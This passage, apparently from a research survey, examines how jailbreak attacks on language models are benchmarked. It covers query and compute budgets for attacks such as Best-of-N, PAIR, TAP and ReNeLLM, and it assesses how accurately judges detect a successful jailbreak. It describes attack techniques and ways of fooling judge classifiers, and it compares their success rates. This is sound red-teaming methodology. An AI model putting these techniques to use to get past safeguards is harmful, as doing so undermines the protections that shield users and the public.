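Repetition achieved less in the tests by Beyer and colleagues. Against Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified requests succeeded in 46% of cases after 50 tries and in 65% after 1,000. Success peaked near temperature 1.0 and dropped sharply above it as the answers became incoherent, which makes the 83% at temperature 2.0 look surprising. The choice of judge may explain the difference. Beyer and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which was designed to raise few false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues used a smaller classifier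 from Huang's team, who had noticed that it accepted some answers consisting only of special symbols. Such a mistake becomes more likely when the classifier judges fifty answers. The models and requests also differed, so the judge may not account for all of the difference.

The figures for Llama 3.1 also show that p varies widely from one request to another. A third of the requests had still not succeeded after 1,000 tries. If p were the same for every request, a 46% success rate after 50 tries would put it at about 1.2%, and practically every request would have succeeded by the thousandth try.

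Best-of-N, an attack that Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, repeats a request up to 10,000 times, making small random changes to its characters before each try. It has no attacker model and doesn't use earlier answers. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that any new attack with many tries per request should have to beat plain repetition, and they recommend Best-of-N as a stronger baseline.

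### Eleven attacks under the same budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven attacks this way. Three use fixed, hand-written templates, one is Best-of-N, and seven use an attacker model, including PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo. Every attack could call the target at most B times per request. The paper reports ASR@B, the share of requests for which the judge accepts at least one of the first B answers.

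The search for each request stops at the first success. Every answer the target generates counts as a call, including refusals, blocked answers, each answer in a batch, and those an attack uses while building its library of strategies. Calculating ASR@b for every b from 1 to B gives a curve instead of a single number.

The main experiments allowed 100 calls and used five targets: two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o, all from 2024, and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models from 2025. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the prompts and Llama Guard 4 was the judge. All targets ran at temperature 0, so Best-of-N could gain only from its changes to the wording.

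Against Llama 3.1 8B on 200 HarmBench requests, TAP's large early lead over Best-of-N disappeared by 100 calls. At five calls, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5%, a gap of 34 requests that is well beyond chance. At 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, a gap of nine requests that on its own would be weak evidence that Best-of-N is the stronger attack.

The averages over all five targets on JailbreakBench's 100 requests follow the same pattern. ReNeLLM, in the last column, rewrites a request and embeds it in another task.

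| Target calls allowed | PAIR | TAP | Best-of-N | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 29.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 92.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 54.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 99.4% |

Among the eight attacks that don't rely on fixed templates, PAIR ranks last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. ReNeLLM ranks first throughout, but the order of the others depends on how many calls the test allows.

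PAIR's decline may partly come from the setup. He et al. ran it as one chain of up to 100 revisions, while Chao et al. recommend 30 separate chains of three because long chains get stuck. With the recommended setup, PAIR might have kept improving after the tenth call.

The averages also hide how much the comparison depends on the target model. On HarmBench with 100 calls, Best-of-N beat TAP by 71.0% to 22.5% against the larger gpt-oss model, but lost by 54.5% to 85.0% against GPT-4o. In a separate test with 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge, TAP was far ahead on newer commercial models: 50% to 7% against GPT-5, 12% to 2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% to 12% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. He and colleagues did not extend that test to 100 calls, so it doesn't show whether Best-of-N would have caught up.

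Hand-written templates did well for the number of queries they used. One of the eight templates in an attack called CodeAttack succeeded on 62% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B with a single call, a higher rate than PAIR or Best-of-N reached with ten. All eight together averaged 90.7% over the five targets, but reached only 33%, 11% and 11% against the three newer commercial models. The ASR of a fixed set of templates stops rising once all of them have been tried.

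He and colleagues resampled the list of requests 2,000 times to see how much the curves depend on which requests were used. The curves kept their broad shapes, though some attacks overlapped at individual budgets. Resampling reuses the original answers and verdicts, so it doesn't measure variation from rerunning the attacks or changing the judge.

### Calls to the attacker model

An attack can make fewer target calls by doing more work before each one. ReNeLLM uses a filter to check whether a rewritten prompt still counts as harmful before sending it to the target. If the prompt fails, the attacker model writes another, up to ten times. He et al. therefore count calls to the attacker model separately. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench. Target calls are the smallest call limit at which an attack reaches the stated ASR, and attacker calls are the average per request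 under that limit.

| Attack | Target calls for 60% | Attacker calls | Target calls for 90% | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |

Among the attacks that use an attacker model, none needs both the fewest target calls and the fewest attacker calls. ReNeLLM reaches 60% with one target call but needs more than twice as many attacker calls as PAIR. Best-of-N needs no attacker calls. The attacker count omits calls to ReNeLLM's filter and to the judge, so preparing a prompt takes more model calls than the table shows.

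### What limits PAIR and TAP had

The TAP paper compared its method with PAIR under unequal query limits. TAP can make at most 340 calls, not the 400 that Mehrotra and colleagues give as its bound, because its search tree starts small.

Judging from its results, PAIR very likely had a limit of 60 calls. It averaged exactly 60.0 calls against Llama-2, where it never succeeded, and none of its averages in the paper's main results is higher. A limit of 60 would also fit 20 streams of three cycles each.

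The published averages partly show how much of TAP's lead over PAIR came from its larger query budget. Against GPT-4-Turbo, TAP succeeded on 42 of 50 requests and averaged 22.5 calls per request, or about 1,125 in total. At most 18 of those successes could have needed more than 60 calls, PAIR's apparent limit, because 19 would have required at least 1,159. TAP would therefore have succeeded on at least 24 requests, or 48%, under that limit, compared with PAIR's 44%. TAP keeps a lead on this target even in the worst case, though possibly a much smaller one than the published 40 points.

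The same calculation doesn't work for Claude 3 Opus. TAP averaged 116.2 calls on that model, so all 30 of its successes could have come after the sixtieth call. Its higher success rate (60%, against 24% for PAIR) could reflect a better search, a longer one, or both.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Studies often measure efficiency by reporting the average number of target calls alongside the ASR. Some average over only the requests on which the attack succeeded, which makes weak attacks look efficient.

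Suppose two attacks can each make up to 100 calls per request. The first succeeds on 10% of requests, always at the fifth call, and uses all 100 calls on each of the others. The second succeeds on 90% of requests, after 20 calls on average.

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 10% | 90% |
| Average calls, successes only | 5 | 20 |
| Average calls, all requests | 90.5 | 28 |
| Total calls per success | 905 | 31 |

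When only successes are counted, the first attack averages a quarter as many queries as the second. This is because it succeeds only on the easiest requests, while the second also succeeds on harder ones, whose longer searches raise its average. An attack can also lower this average by stopping its searches early.

Counting all requests removes the distortion. He and colleagues do this by recording every failed request as using the full budget B. The average still depends on B, because a higher limit adds calls to each failure. Dividing the average by the ASR gives the number of calls per success, which can rank the attacks differently. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged 116.2 calls per request and PAIR 55.0, but TAP used fewer calls per success, 194 compared with 229 for PAIR.

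The TAP paper seems to mix the two kinds of average, with some entries probably covering only successes and others covering all requests. In one experiment, Mehrotra and colleagues put the safety classifier Llama Guard behind each target to block harmful answers. PAIR then succeeded on 4% of requests against Llama-2, with a reported average of 15.7 calls. If the limit was 60 calls per request, the failures alone would have brought the average over all requests to at least 57.6. The averages for several other targets, including GPT-4-Turbo (22% success, 15.3 calls), would also be too low to cover all requests, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus could cover them.

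At least one of TAP's averages in that experiment includes failures, since TAP averaged 60.3 calls on Llama-2 with no successes. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that TAP sends more queries than PAIR to protected models, but part of that difference may come from how the queries were counted.

### Target calls or computation

Target calls are easy to count, but some require more computing than others. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring an attack by the computing it requires. They take the idea from cryptography, where a system's strength is its work factor, the effort needed to break it. If one model complies on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have an ASR of 100% in a test that allows ten attempts.

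Ehghaghi and colleagues measure computing in floating-point operations, each an elementary calculation with decimal numbers. Processing L tokens (words or parts of words) with a model of N parameters takes about 2 × N × L operations. They add up the operations of the target, the attacker model and the judge, plus those of any optimisation in the attack. They then plot the share of successful attacks against the running total and read off how many TFLOPs (trillions of operations) an attack needs to reach 50%.

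Three attacks were tested on ten open-weight models with at most ten queries per request. Against the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model before any safety training, all three succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. Reaching 50% took 9.2 TFLOPs with a set of templates, 11.2 with PAIR and 59.3 with the character-string attack, a difference that the 100% ASRs don't show.

Comparisons between targets are harder to interpret. Moving from the 0.5-billion-parameter to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lowered the templates' ASR only from 99% to 94%, while the computing needed to reach 50% rose from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. Some of that rise is unrelated to safety, because a model with fourteen times the parameters needs about fourteen times the computing to write the same answer. It would therefore count as harder to break even if it refused just as often. Beyer and colleagues avoid this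 by dividing the operations by the number of parameters when they compare models.

The absolute compute figures in *Risk Under Pressure* are also doubtful. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, an average input of roughly 2,000 tokens, so by the paper's own formula one verdict would take about 32 TFLOPs. Yet the paper reports only 8.2 TFLOPs for the templates to reach 50% against the smallest Qwen model, a total that should include at least one verdict. If the reported totals understate the judge's share, the attacks are closer together in compute than they appear.

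The choice of unit matters most when one attack relies on preparation and another on repetition. Beyer and colleagues calculated how many plain 256-token answers an attacker could get with the computing used for one optimisation step. With Vicuna 13B attacking Llama 3.1 8B, one PAIR step takes as much computing as 35 answers. A step of the character-string attack takes as much as 92. A PAIR step and a plain repetition each count as one target call, but with the same computing, an attacker who only repeats gets 35 tries for every PAIR step. If p is 1%, those 35 tries give a 30% chance of success.

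Beyer and colleagues used this to improve existing attacks. They stopped optimising the prompt earlier and drew many answers, whereas the original attacks used nearly all their computing on the prompt and drew only one. With the same amount of computing, this raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points. Matching the harm that the original attacks achieved took the least computing when they drew 100 to 200 answers.

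They also suspected that attacks such as PAIR succeed mainly because each step brings another answer, and less because the prompts get better. To check, they drew fifty answers to each step's prompt and compared the success rates with that of the first prompt. Only the character-string attack and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts over successive steps. This is more direct evidence on refinement than the ablations in the PAIR paper, and it suggests that PAIR's revisions help modestly.

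The appropriate unit depends on the attacker. Someone attacking a commercial service faces rate limits and may lose the account after repeated harmful prompts, so target calls are scarce. Outsiders also can't calculate how much computation such a service uses, because the companies don't publish the size of their models. Both are reasons that He and colleagues give for choosing target calls. An attacker who has downloaded a model can query it unnoticed, so the constraint is computation. Neither unit includes the labour of writing templates by hand. Money can also matter less than either count suggests, since Mehrotra and colleagues put the cost of running TAP against commercial models at under three dollars per request in 2024.

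### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Testers also have to pay for their calls, and few can afford thousands for every request. If a test has drawn n answers per request, it can at least estimate the success rate for any smaller number k. For a request with c successes among its n answers, the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

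where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 50 answers, the estimate for ten tries is 36%. Averaging over requests gives the whole curve up to n without any new calls. This works for repeated sampling, where the order of the tries doesn't matter, but not for PAIR or TAP.

Estimating the success rate for more than n tries is harder. A request with no success in 50 tries may be one that the target never fulfils, or it may have a chance of success per try, p, of 1%, in which case 50 failures in a row happen 60% of the time. After 392 tries, the first kind of request would still have no success, while the second would almost certainly have at least one. The data from 50 tries can't distinguish the two kinds for any single request, so any forecast needs an assumption about how p is distributed across requests.

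A common choice for unknown probabilities is the beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, allow anything from nearly equal values to a split between almost 0 and almost 1. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the expected ASR after K tries is

Suppose each query for a given harmful request succeeds independently with probability p, and p varies across requests according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The expected share of requests jailbroken within K queries is then 1 − [(b/(a + b)) · ((b + 1)/(a + b + 1)) · … · ((b + K − 1)/(a + b + K − 1))]. Each additional query multiplies the bracketed product by a factor below 1, so the expected success rate rises with the query budget even when the attacker and target models stay the same.

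With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the one-shot rate is 20%, as for models A and B, and it rises to 39% after five tries, 61% after 50 and 78% after 1,000. It climbs slowly because the requests still unbroken are increasingly the resistant ones. A tester could fit a and b to the results of a small test and use them to forecast the rate for larger budgets, but the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the distribution near zero, where a small test provides the least information.

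Feng and colleagues (2026) developed SABER for this problem in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. He and colleagues say it models how success grows with the number of samples, and note that it applies to attacks based on sampling rather than to black-box attacks in general. That limit is hard to avoid, because when an attack learns from its failures, its probability of success, p, changes during the search.

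### Turns and conversations

Query budgets are easiest to misread in multi-turn attacks, where the attacker converses with the target. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one such attack may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% for five-turn conversations and 35% for a single turn, and attributes the gain to the attack adapting to earlier replies. But if every try had an independent 35% chance of success on every request, five single-turn tries would succeed on 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, of requests. More tries could therefore account for the entire gain. They may account for only part of it, because 88% is an upper limit and the rate would be lower if some requests were harder than others. Running the single-turn attack five times on each request would show how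 much the conversation adds.

*MultiBreak* (2026) supports the opposite view. It compares single prompts with conversations that have the same harmful aims. Conversations succeeded more often, and the gap widened with the number of turns. The comparison counts each conversation as one attempt, but a six-turn conversation uses six target calls while a single prompt uses one. Whether this is unfair depends on which replies the judge evaluates. If it evaluates every reply, each turn is another chance to succeed. If it evaluates only the last reply, the earlier turns are preparation, and the higher rate is better evidence that conversation itself weakens the target.

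Some studies now try to equalise the number of target calls across attacks. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gives each multi-turn attack one conversation of at most five turns per request, and gives single-turn attacks roughly the same number of calls. It therefore limits PAIR to five calls, although PAIR's standard setting allows 90. This is a fair comparison at five calls, but PAIR's ASR is still rising steeply at that point. In the averages reported by He and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 29.8% of requests with five calls and 54.4% with 100.

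Yang and colleagues (2025) address the question directly in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*. Beyer and colleagues cite it to support their suspicion that attacks often gain more from additional samples than from better prompts.

Attacks that make the same number of calls can still use different amounts of computing. At each turn of a conversation, the target processes all the earlier text again, unless the system stores and reuses its earlier calculations. Without that reuse, if every turn adds the same amount of text, five turns require processing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units, compared with five for separate prompts.

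## How well judges recognise a real jailbreak

All the success rates so far depend on a judge's verdicts. Judges sometimes accept harmless answers, which raises the measured rate, or reject real jailbreaks, which lowers it. How often they make each mistake varies with the judge, the attack, the target and the study's definition of success.

### What each kind of judge counts as success

The simplest judge searches an answer for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I apologize", and counts a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it doesn't check whether the answer does what the request asked. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to advertise laundry detergent to children as something to eat. The model warned parents of the danger instead, and this counted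 as a jailbreak because the warning didn't open with a stock refusal.

A judge's mistakes can account for almost all of an attack's measured success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and translates the answers back into English. Across 50 requests and three models, the attack success rate was 96.0% when judged by phrase matching and 2.7% when judged by the content of the answers. The team read 50 of the answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

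Some judges are classifiers trained on labelled examples. HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, takes the request and the answer and predicts whether the answer shows the requested behaviour. Llama Guard has the broader task of labelling a prompt and its answer as safe or unsafe. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that general classifiers of harmful text do not measure jailbreak success. An answer can be toxic without fulfilling the request, or fulfil it in neutral language.

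Other studies prompt a general-purpose model to act as judge. JailbreakBench has the judge give one overall verdict. JailbreakRadar, another benchmark, counts a jailbreak as successful if the answer meets three conditions: it adds something to the prompt, provides some of the requested information or shows willingness to do so, and stays relevant to the request. An incomplete or fictional answer can meet all three.

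A rubric divides the judgement into smaller questions. The StrongREJECT rubric first asks whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8,

which is 0 for every refusal and 1 for a fully specific and convincing answer. A study still has to choose the score at which an answer counts as a jailbreak. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. JailMeter first extracts the relevant parts of the answer, then judges whether they answer the request completely.

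Human labels are the usual reference for checking all of these methods. However, *JailbreakEval* (2024) reports that human labelling had fallen to third among the methods in use because of its cost. One team paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) notes that manual evaluation usually relies on one or very few annotators.

### From error rates to a measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real jailbreaks that it recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it calls jailbreaks. Let a be the true success rate when the target gives one answer per request. The rate that a study should expect to measure is then

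expected ASR = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a).

The successes that a judge counts include both real jailbreaks that it recognises and harmless answers that it accepts by mistake. Precision is the share of counted successes that are real jailbreaks.

Take a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and a target that really gives way on 5% of requests. The measured rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14%, almost three times the true rate. Precision is 0.045/0.14, or about 32%, so two of every three reported jailbreaks are harmless. The same judge does much better on more vulnerable targets:

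| True rate | Measured rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | 97% |

False positives matter most for well-defended targets, because nearly all of their answers are harmless and the judge could mistake any of them for a jailbreak. When the true success rate is above 50%, this judge misses more jailbreaks than it wrongly reports, so the measured rate is too low.

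If TPR and FPR are known, solving the formula for a recovers the true rate:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, the corrected success rate is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the judge must do better than guessing, so that TPR exceeds FPR.

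TPR and FPR are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled. Suppose the FPR of 10% came from five mistakes on 50 harmless answers. Two more mistakes would have made it 14%, and the corrected success rate would have been zero instead of 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another problem, which is that the correction magnifies errors in the measured rate when TPR and FPR are close together. An error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes 1.25 points after correction if TPR and FPR differ by 0.8, and ten points if they differ by 0.1.

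A measured success rate of zero may mean that every attack failed, or that the judge missed the ones that succeeded. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a judge-reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless independent human labels are available.

### Equal accuracy can still favour one model

If a judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on two targets, the measured difference in their attack success rates is, on average, the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. This makes the gap look smaller, but on average the judge still ranks the targets correctly. If the judge's error rates differ between the targets, it can create a gap where none exists.

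Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give way on exactly half of the requests and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |
| Second model | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |

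Most of the judge's mistakes are false alarms with the first model and missed jailbreaks with the second. The total number of mistakes is the same for both, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference.

A judge's error rate can differ between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of answering safely for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Attacks that add meaningless strings to a request may cause the same problem, because the target may reply with nonsense that the judge counts as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that studies report a judge's error rates separately for each target and attack.

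### How PAIR and TAP checked their judges

For the 2024 revision of the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 pairs of prompts and answers for AdvBench requests. Three expert annotators labelled each pair, with 95% agreement, and their majority label served as the reference.

| Judge | Agreement with people | FPR | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
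| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Small BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4's judgments matched people's most often, but Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as their judge. They thought it more important to avoid calling harmless behaviour a jailbreak, even if this lowered the success rates of all attacks. They report that Llama Guard had the lowest false positive rate, although the BERT classifier's was lower and GPT-4-Turbo's was the same. Llama Guard is also freely available, so others can reproduce the results.

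The sample is small for choosing between judges. All the published percentages fit a set of 43 jailbreaks and 57 harmless answers. If that was the split, GPT-4 mistook nine harmless answers for jailbreaks and Llama Guard mistook four. The difference in missed jailbreaks is much clearer, since GPT-4 missed three and Llama Guard missed 20.

Whether GPT-4 or Llama Guard gives the more accurate success rate depends on how often attacks on the target really succeed. With one answer per request and a true rate of 5%, these error rates imply a measured rate of about 20% for GPT-4 and 9% for Llama Guard, so Llama Guard is closer. With a true rate of 50%, they imply 55% and 30%, so GPT-4 is much closer.

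These figures can't be used to correct PAIR's published rates. A judge that misses 47% of jailbreaks can't report a success rate above 53% when it scores one answer per request, yet PAIR's ASR against Vicuna was 88% under Llama Guard. The correction would turn this into an impossible 176%. PAIR could collect up to 90 answers per request, which gave the judge up to 90 chances to accept one. The judge's error rates may also have differed on Vicuna's answers.

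TAP used GPT-4 as its judge, and Mehrotra and colleagues report that it had a false positive rate of 13% and missed no jailbreaks. They also labelled the results of their main experiment by hand, counting a response as a jailbreak only if it fell in the most serious category of a published labelling guide. The table gives the attack success rate according to GPT-4 and then according to the human labels, for targets from 2023 and 2024.

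| Target | PAIR: GPT-4 → people | TAP: GPT-4 → people |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 94% → 82% | 98% → 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% → 68% | 76% → 80% |
| GPT-4 | 60% → 60% | 90% → 74% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 44% → 58% | 84% → 76% |
| GPT-4o | 78% → 62% | 94% → 88% |
| PaLM-2 | 86% → 62% | 98% → 70% |
| Gemini Pro | 81% → 62% | 96% → 76% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% → 22% | 60% → 42% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0% → 0% | 4% → 4% |

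TAP still outperforms PAIR on every target, which supports the paper's main conclusion, but its lead shrinks on seven of the nine targets and grows only on GPT-4o.

Three of the rates are higher under human labels, which suggests that the judge, GPT-4, misses some jailbreaks. Against GPT-4-Turbo, PAIR's rate rises by 14 points, so for at least seven of the 50 requests, people found a jailbreak where GPT-4 had recorded a failure. One possible reason is that an answer counted as a jailbreak only if GPT-4 scored it ten out of ten, while people accepted some answers with lower scores.

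### Two audits of the same 596 answers

When Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench, they collected 596 answers to test its classifier, and three annotators labelled each one. At least two of the three called 270 of the answers (45%) jailbreaks. Two studies from 2026 have since used these answers to compare other judges.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested HarmBench's classifier and three small open models prompted for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer complied with the request. The last column of the table is calculated from the published error rates and the number of jailbreaks (270).

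| Judge | Precision | TPR | Share it would call jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same answers could therefore produce an ASR anywhere from 3% to 53%. The classifier labelled too many answers as jailbreaks, while the general models missed between a third and nearly all of the real ones. The test favours the classifier, though, because the answers come from its own validation set. Gao also did not tune the question put to the general models, so the wording may explain part of their poor results, and did not test any large commercial models.

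Harmless framing can make a judge miss a jailbreak. Gao took answers that each judge had correctly classified as jailbreaks and added innocuous text around them, leaving the harmful part unchanged. At least one version of the added text reversed the verdict in 57% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and all 16 cases for Qwen2.5-3B. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in only 3.4% of cases. Two annotators checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after discussing five disagreements, found that all 80 still contained the harmful content. Some attacks lead the target model to add such framing itself, and a judge sensitive to it would underrate those attacks in particular.

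The classifier was vulnerable to a different method. Using its internal parameters, Gao computed strings of characters that reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts.

Gao recommends correcting a reported ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision. The result is the share of requests with a correctly recognised jailbreak, which equals the true rate only if the judge misses none. A more serious problem is that precision depends on how common jailbreaks are. On the 596 answers, the classifier's FPR works out at about 16%. Against a target with a true rate of 5%, the measured ASR would be about 20%, and multiplying it by the precision of 83.5% would still leave 17%. The correction based on TPR and FPR would return 5%.

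Davis and colleagues used the 596 answers to test a new kind of judge, the semantic reconstruction game. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads only the answer and writes down the request that its content would fulfil. If the answer contains nothing substantive, the verdict is "no jailbreak".
2. A model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
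3. A model compares the original request with the reconstruction and one decoy, and chooses the one that asks for the same thing, or neither. It does this for each decoy.
4. The answer counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

The idea is that an answer that really fulfils a request should reveal what the request was. Davis and colleagues compared the game with three other methods. They ran each method that needs a language model on three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the ranges show the lowest and highest results among these models.

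| Method | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction game | 39–71% | 5–9% |
| Plain yes-or-no question | 1–59% | 1–18% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 13–23% | 4–7% |
| Refusal phrases | 90% | 44% |

With each of the three models, the game's scores were closer on average to the human labels than any other method's, but the game missed 29% to 61% of real jailbreaks. In a separate test on answers sorted by type, it accepted at most about one of 102 refusals. Among real jailbreaks, it recognised 12 to 28 of 34 substantive harmful answers and 13 to 23 of 34 incomplete ones, depending on the model. Most of the misses occurred because the answer didn't reveal enough for the model to reconstruct the request.

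Davis and colleagues accept missing some jailbreaks because they believe that false positives inflate published success rates. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid exaggerating an attack. But missed jailbreaks are the more dangerous mistake when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and they warn against using the game alone for that purpose.

The paper reports that changing only the judge model can move an ASR by 82 percentage points. With the plain question, an improved version of the character-string attack scored 6% under one judge model and 88% under another. With the game, the same attack scored between 36% and 48%. PAIR scored between 8% and 84% with the plain question. However, the judge model also guided the attack in these experiments, so the answers differed as well as the verdicts. On the fixed set of 596 answers, the share that the plain question labelled as jailbreaks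 ranged from about 1% to 36% across judge models, which is still a large difference at about 35 points.

### Six published judges under equal conditions

Mu compared six published judges on two other sets of human-labelled answers. JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, 73 of them jailbreaks, and is harder because the refusals were removed. Mu ran HarmBench's classifier as released and the other five judges on the same 27-billion-parameter model, so that differences between those five would reflect their methods. Mu chose a version of the model without safety training, because such training can make a judge refuse to read harmful text, which adds errors.

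JADES was the most accurate on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, at 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier third. The two judges that prompt a model for a single verdict, JailbreakBench's and JailbreakRadar's, did noticeably worse, so breaking the judgement into parts seems to help.

JailbreakBench's judge shows that a plausible overall success rate is weak evidence of accurate judging. Its accuracy on JailMeter-Eva was 85.5%, but a judge that rejected every answer would have reached 78%. Its published scores, including a precision of 64.7%, imply that it correctly accepted 55 jailbreaks, wrongly accepted 30 other answers and missed 18 jailbreaks. It would have reported a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out, which would not have happened with a less vulnerable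 target.

One dataset comes from the team that built the judge JADES and the other from the team that built JailMeter, so the labels may reflect each team's idea of a successful jailbreak. This probably doesn't explain the ranking, because JADES also ranked first on the JailMeter team's dataset, where JailMeter finished outside the top three.

The good result for StrongREJECT is hard to reconcile with the tests by Davis and colleagues, in which the same rubric missed at least 77% of jailbreaks. Their judge models were smaller, had normal safety training and scored different answers. The models also seem to have applied the rubric badly. The published formula gives every refusal a score of zero, but refusals in their tests averaged about 0.3. A rubric's accuracy in one study may therefore not carry over to another judge model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* makes the same point about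 its own StrongREJECT-style judge, which used a different model from the original.

### A judge for current frontier models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, validated their judge on much newer targets, using 600 answers they had labelled from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The judge uses GPT-5.4-mini to score how far an answer complies, how relevant it is, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a jailbreak only if it passes the thresholds for all three scores. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

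The judge's error rates varied by subject. It missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, and its FPR was 7.6% for chemical weapons and below 3% in the other subjects. The validation may also slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the team re-examined only the answers on which the judge and the human label disagreed. Correcting labels only in those cases can only raise agreement.

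The leaderboard's main result counts "universal" jailbreaks, which are prompts that succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. Because the judge misses some real jailbreaks, this threshold is stricter than it looks. If the judge recognises 67% of real jailbreaks in biology, a prompt that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and fail to qualify. The actual effect is probably smaller. The judge is likely to miss vague answers more often than detailed ones, and an expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3.

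This kind of calibration has to be repeated for new targets and attacks. Gao cites a 2026 audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, in which judges became less accurate when the attack, the model or the data changed.

### When people disagree

Judges can disagree about the same attack, and human labels are needed to determine which verdicts are wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, PAIR's average attack success rate over three models was 91% under phrase matching, 46% under a trained classifier and 21% under a StrongREJECT-style rubric. The classifier gave a higher rate than the rubric for PAIR, but a lower one for an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story (0% against 37%).

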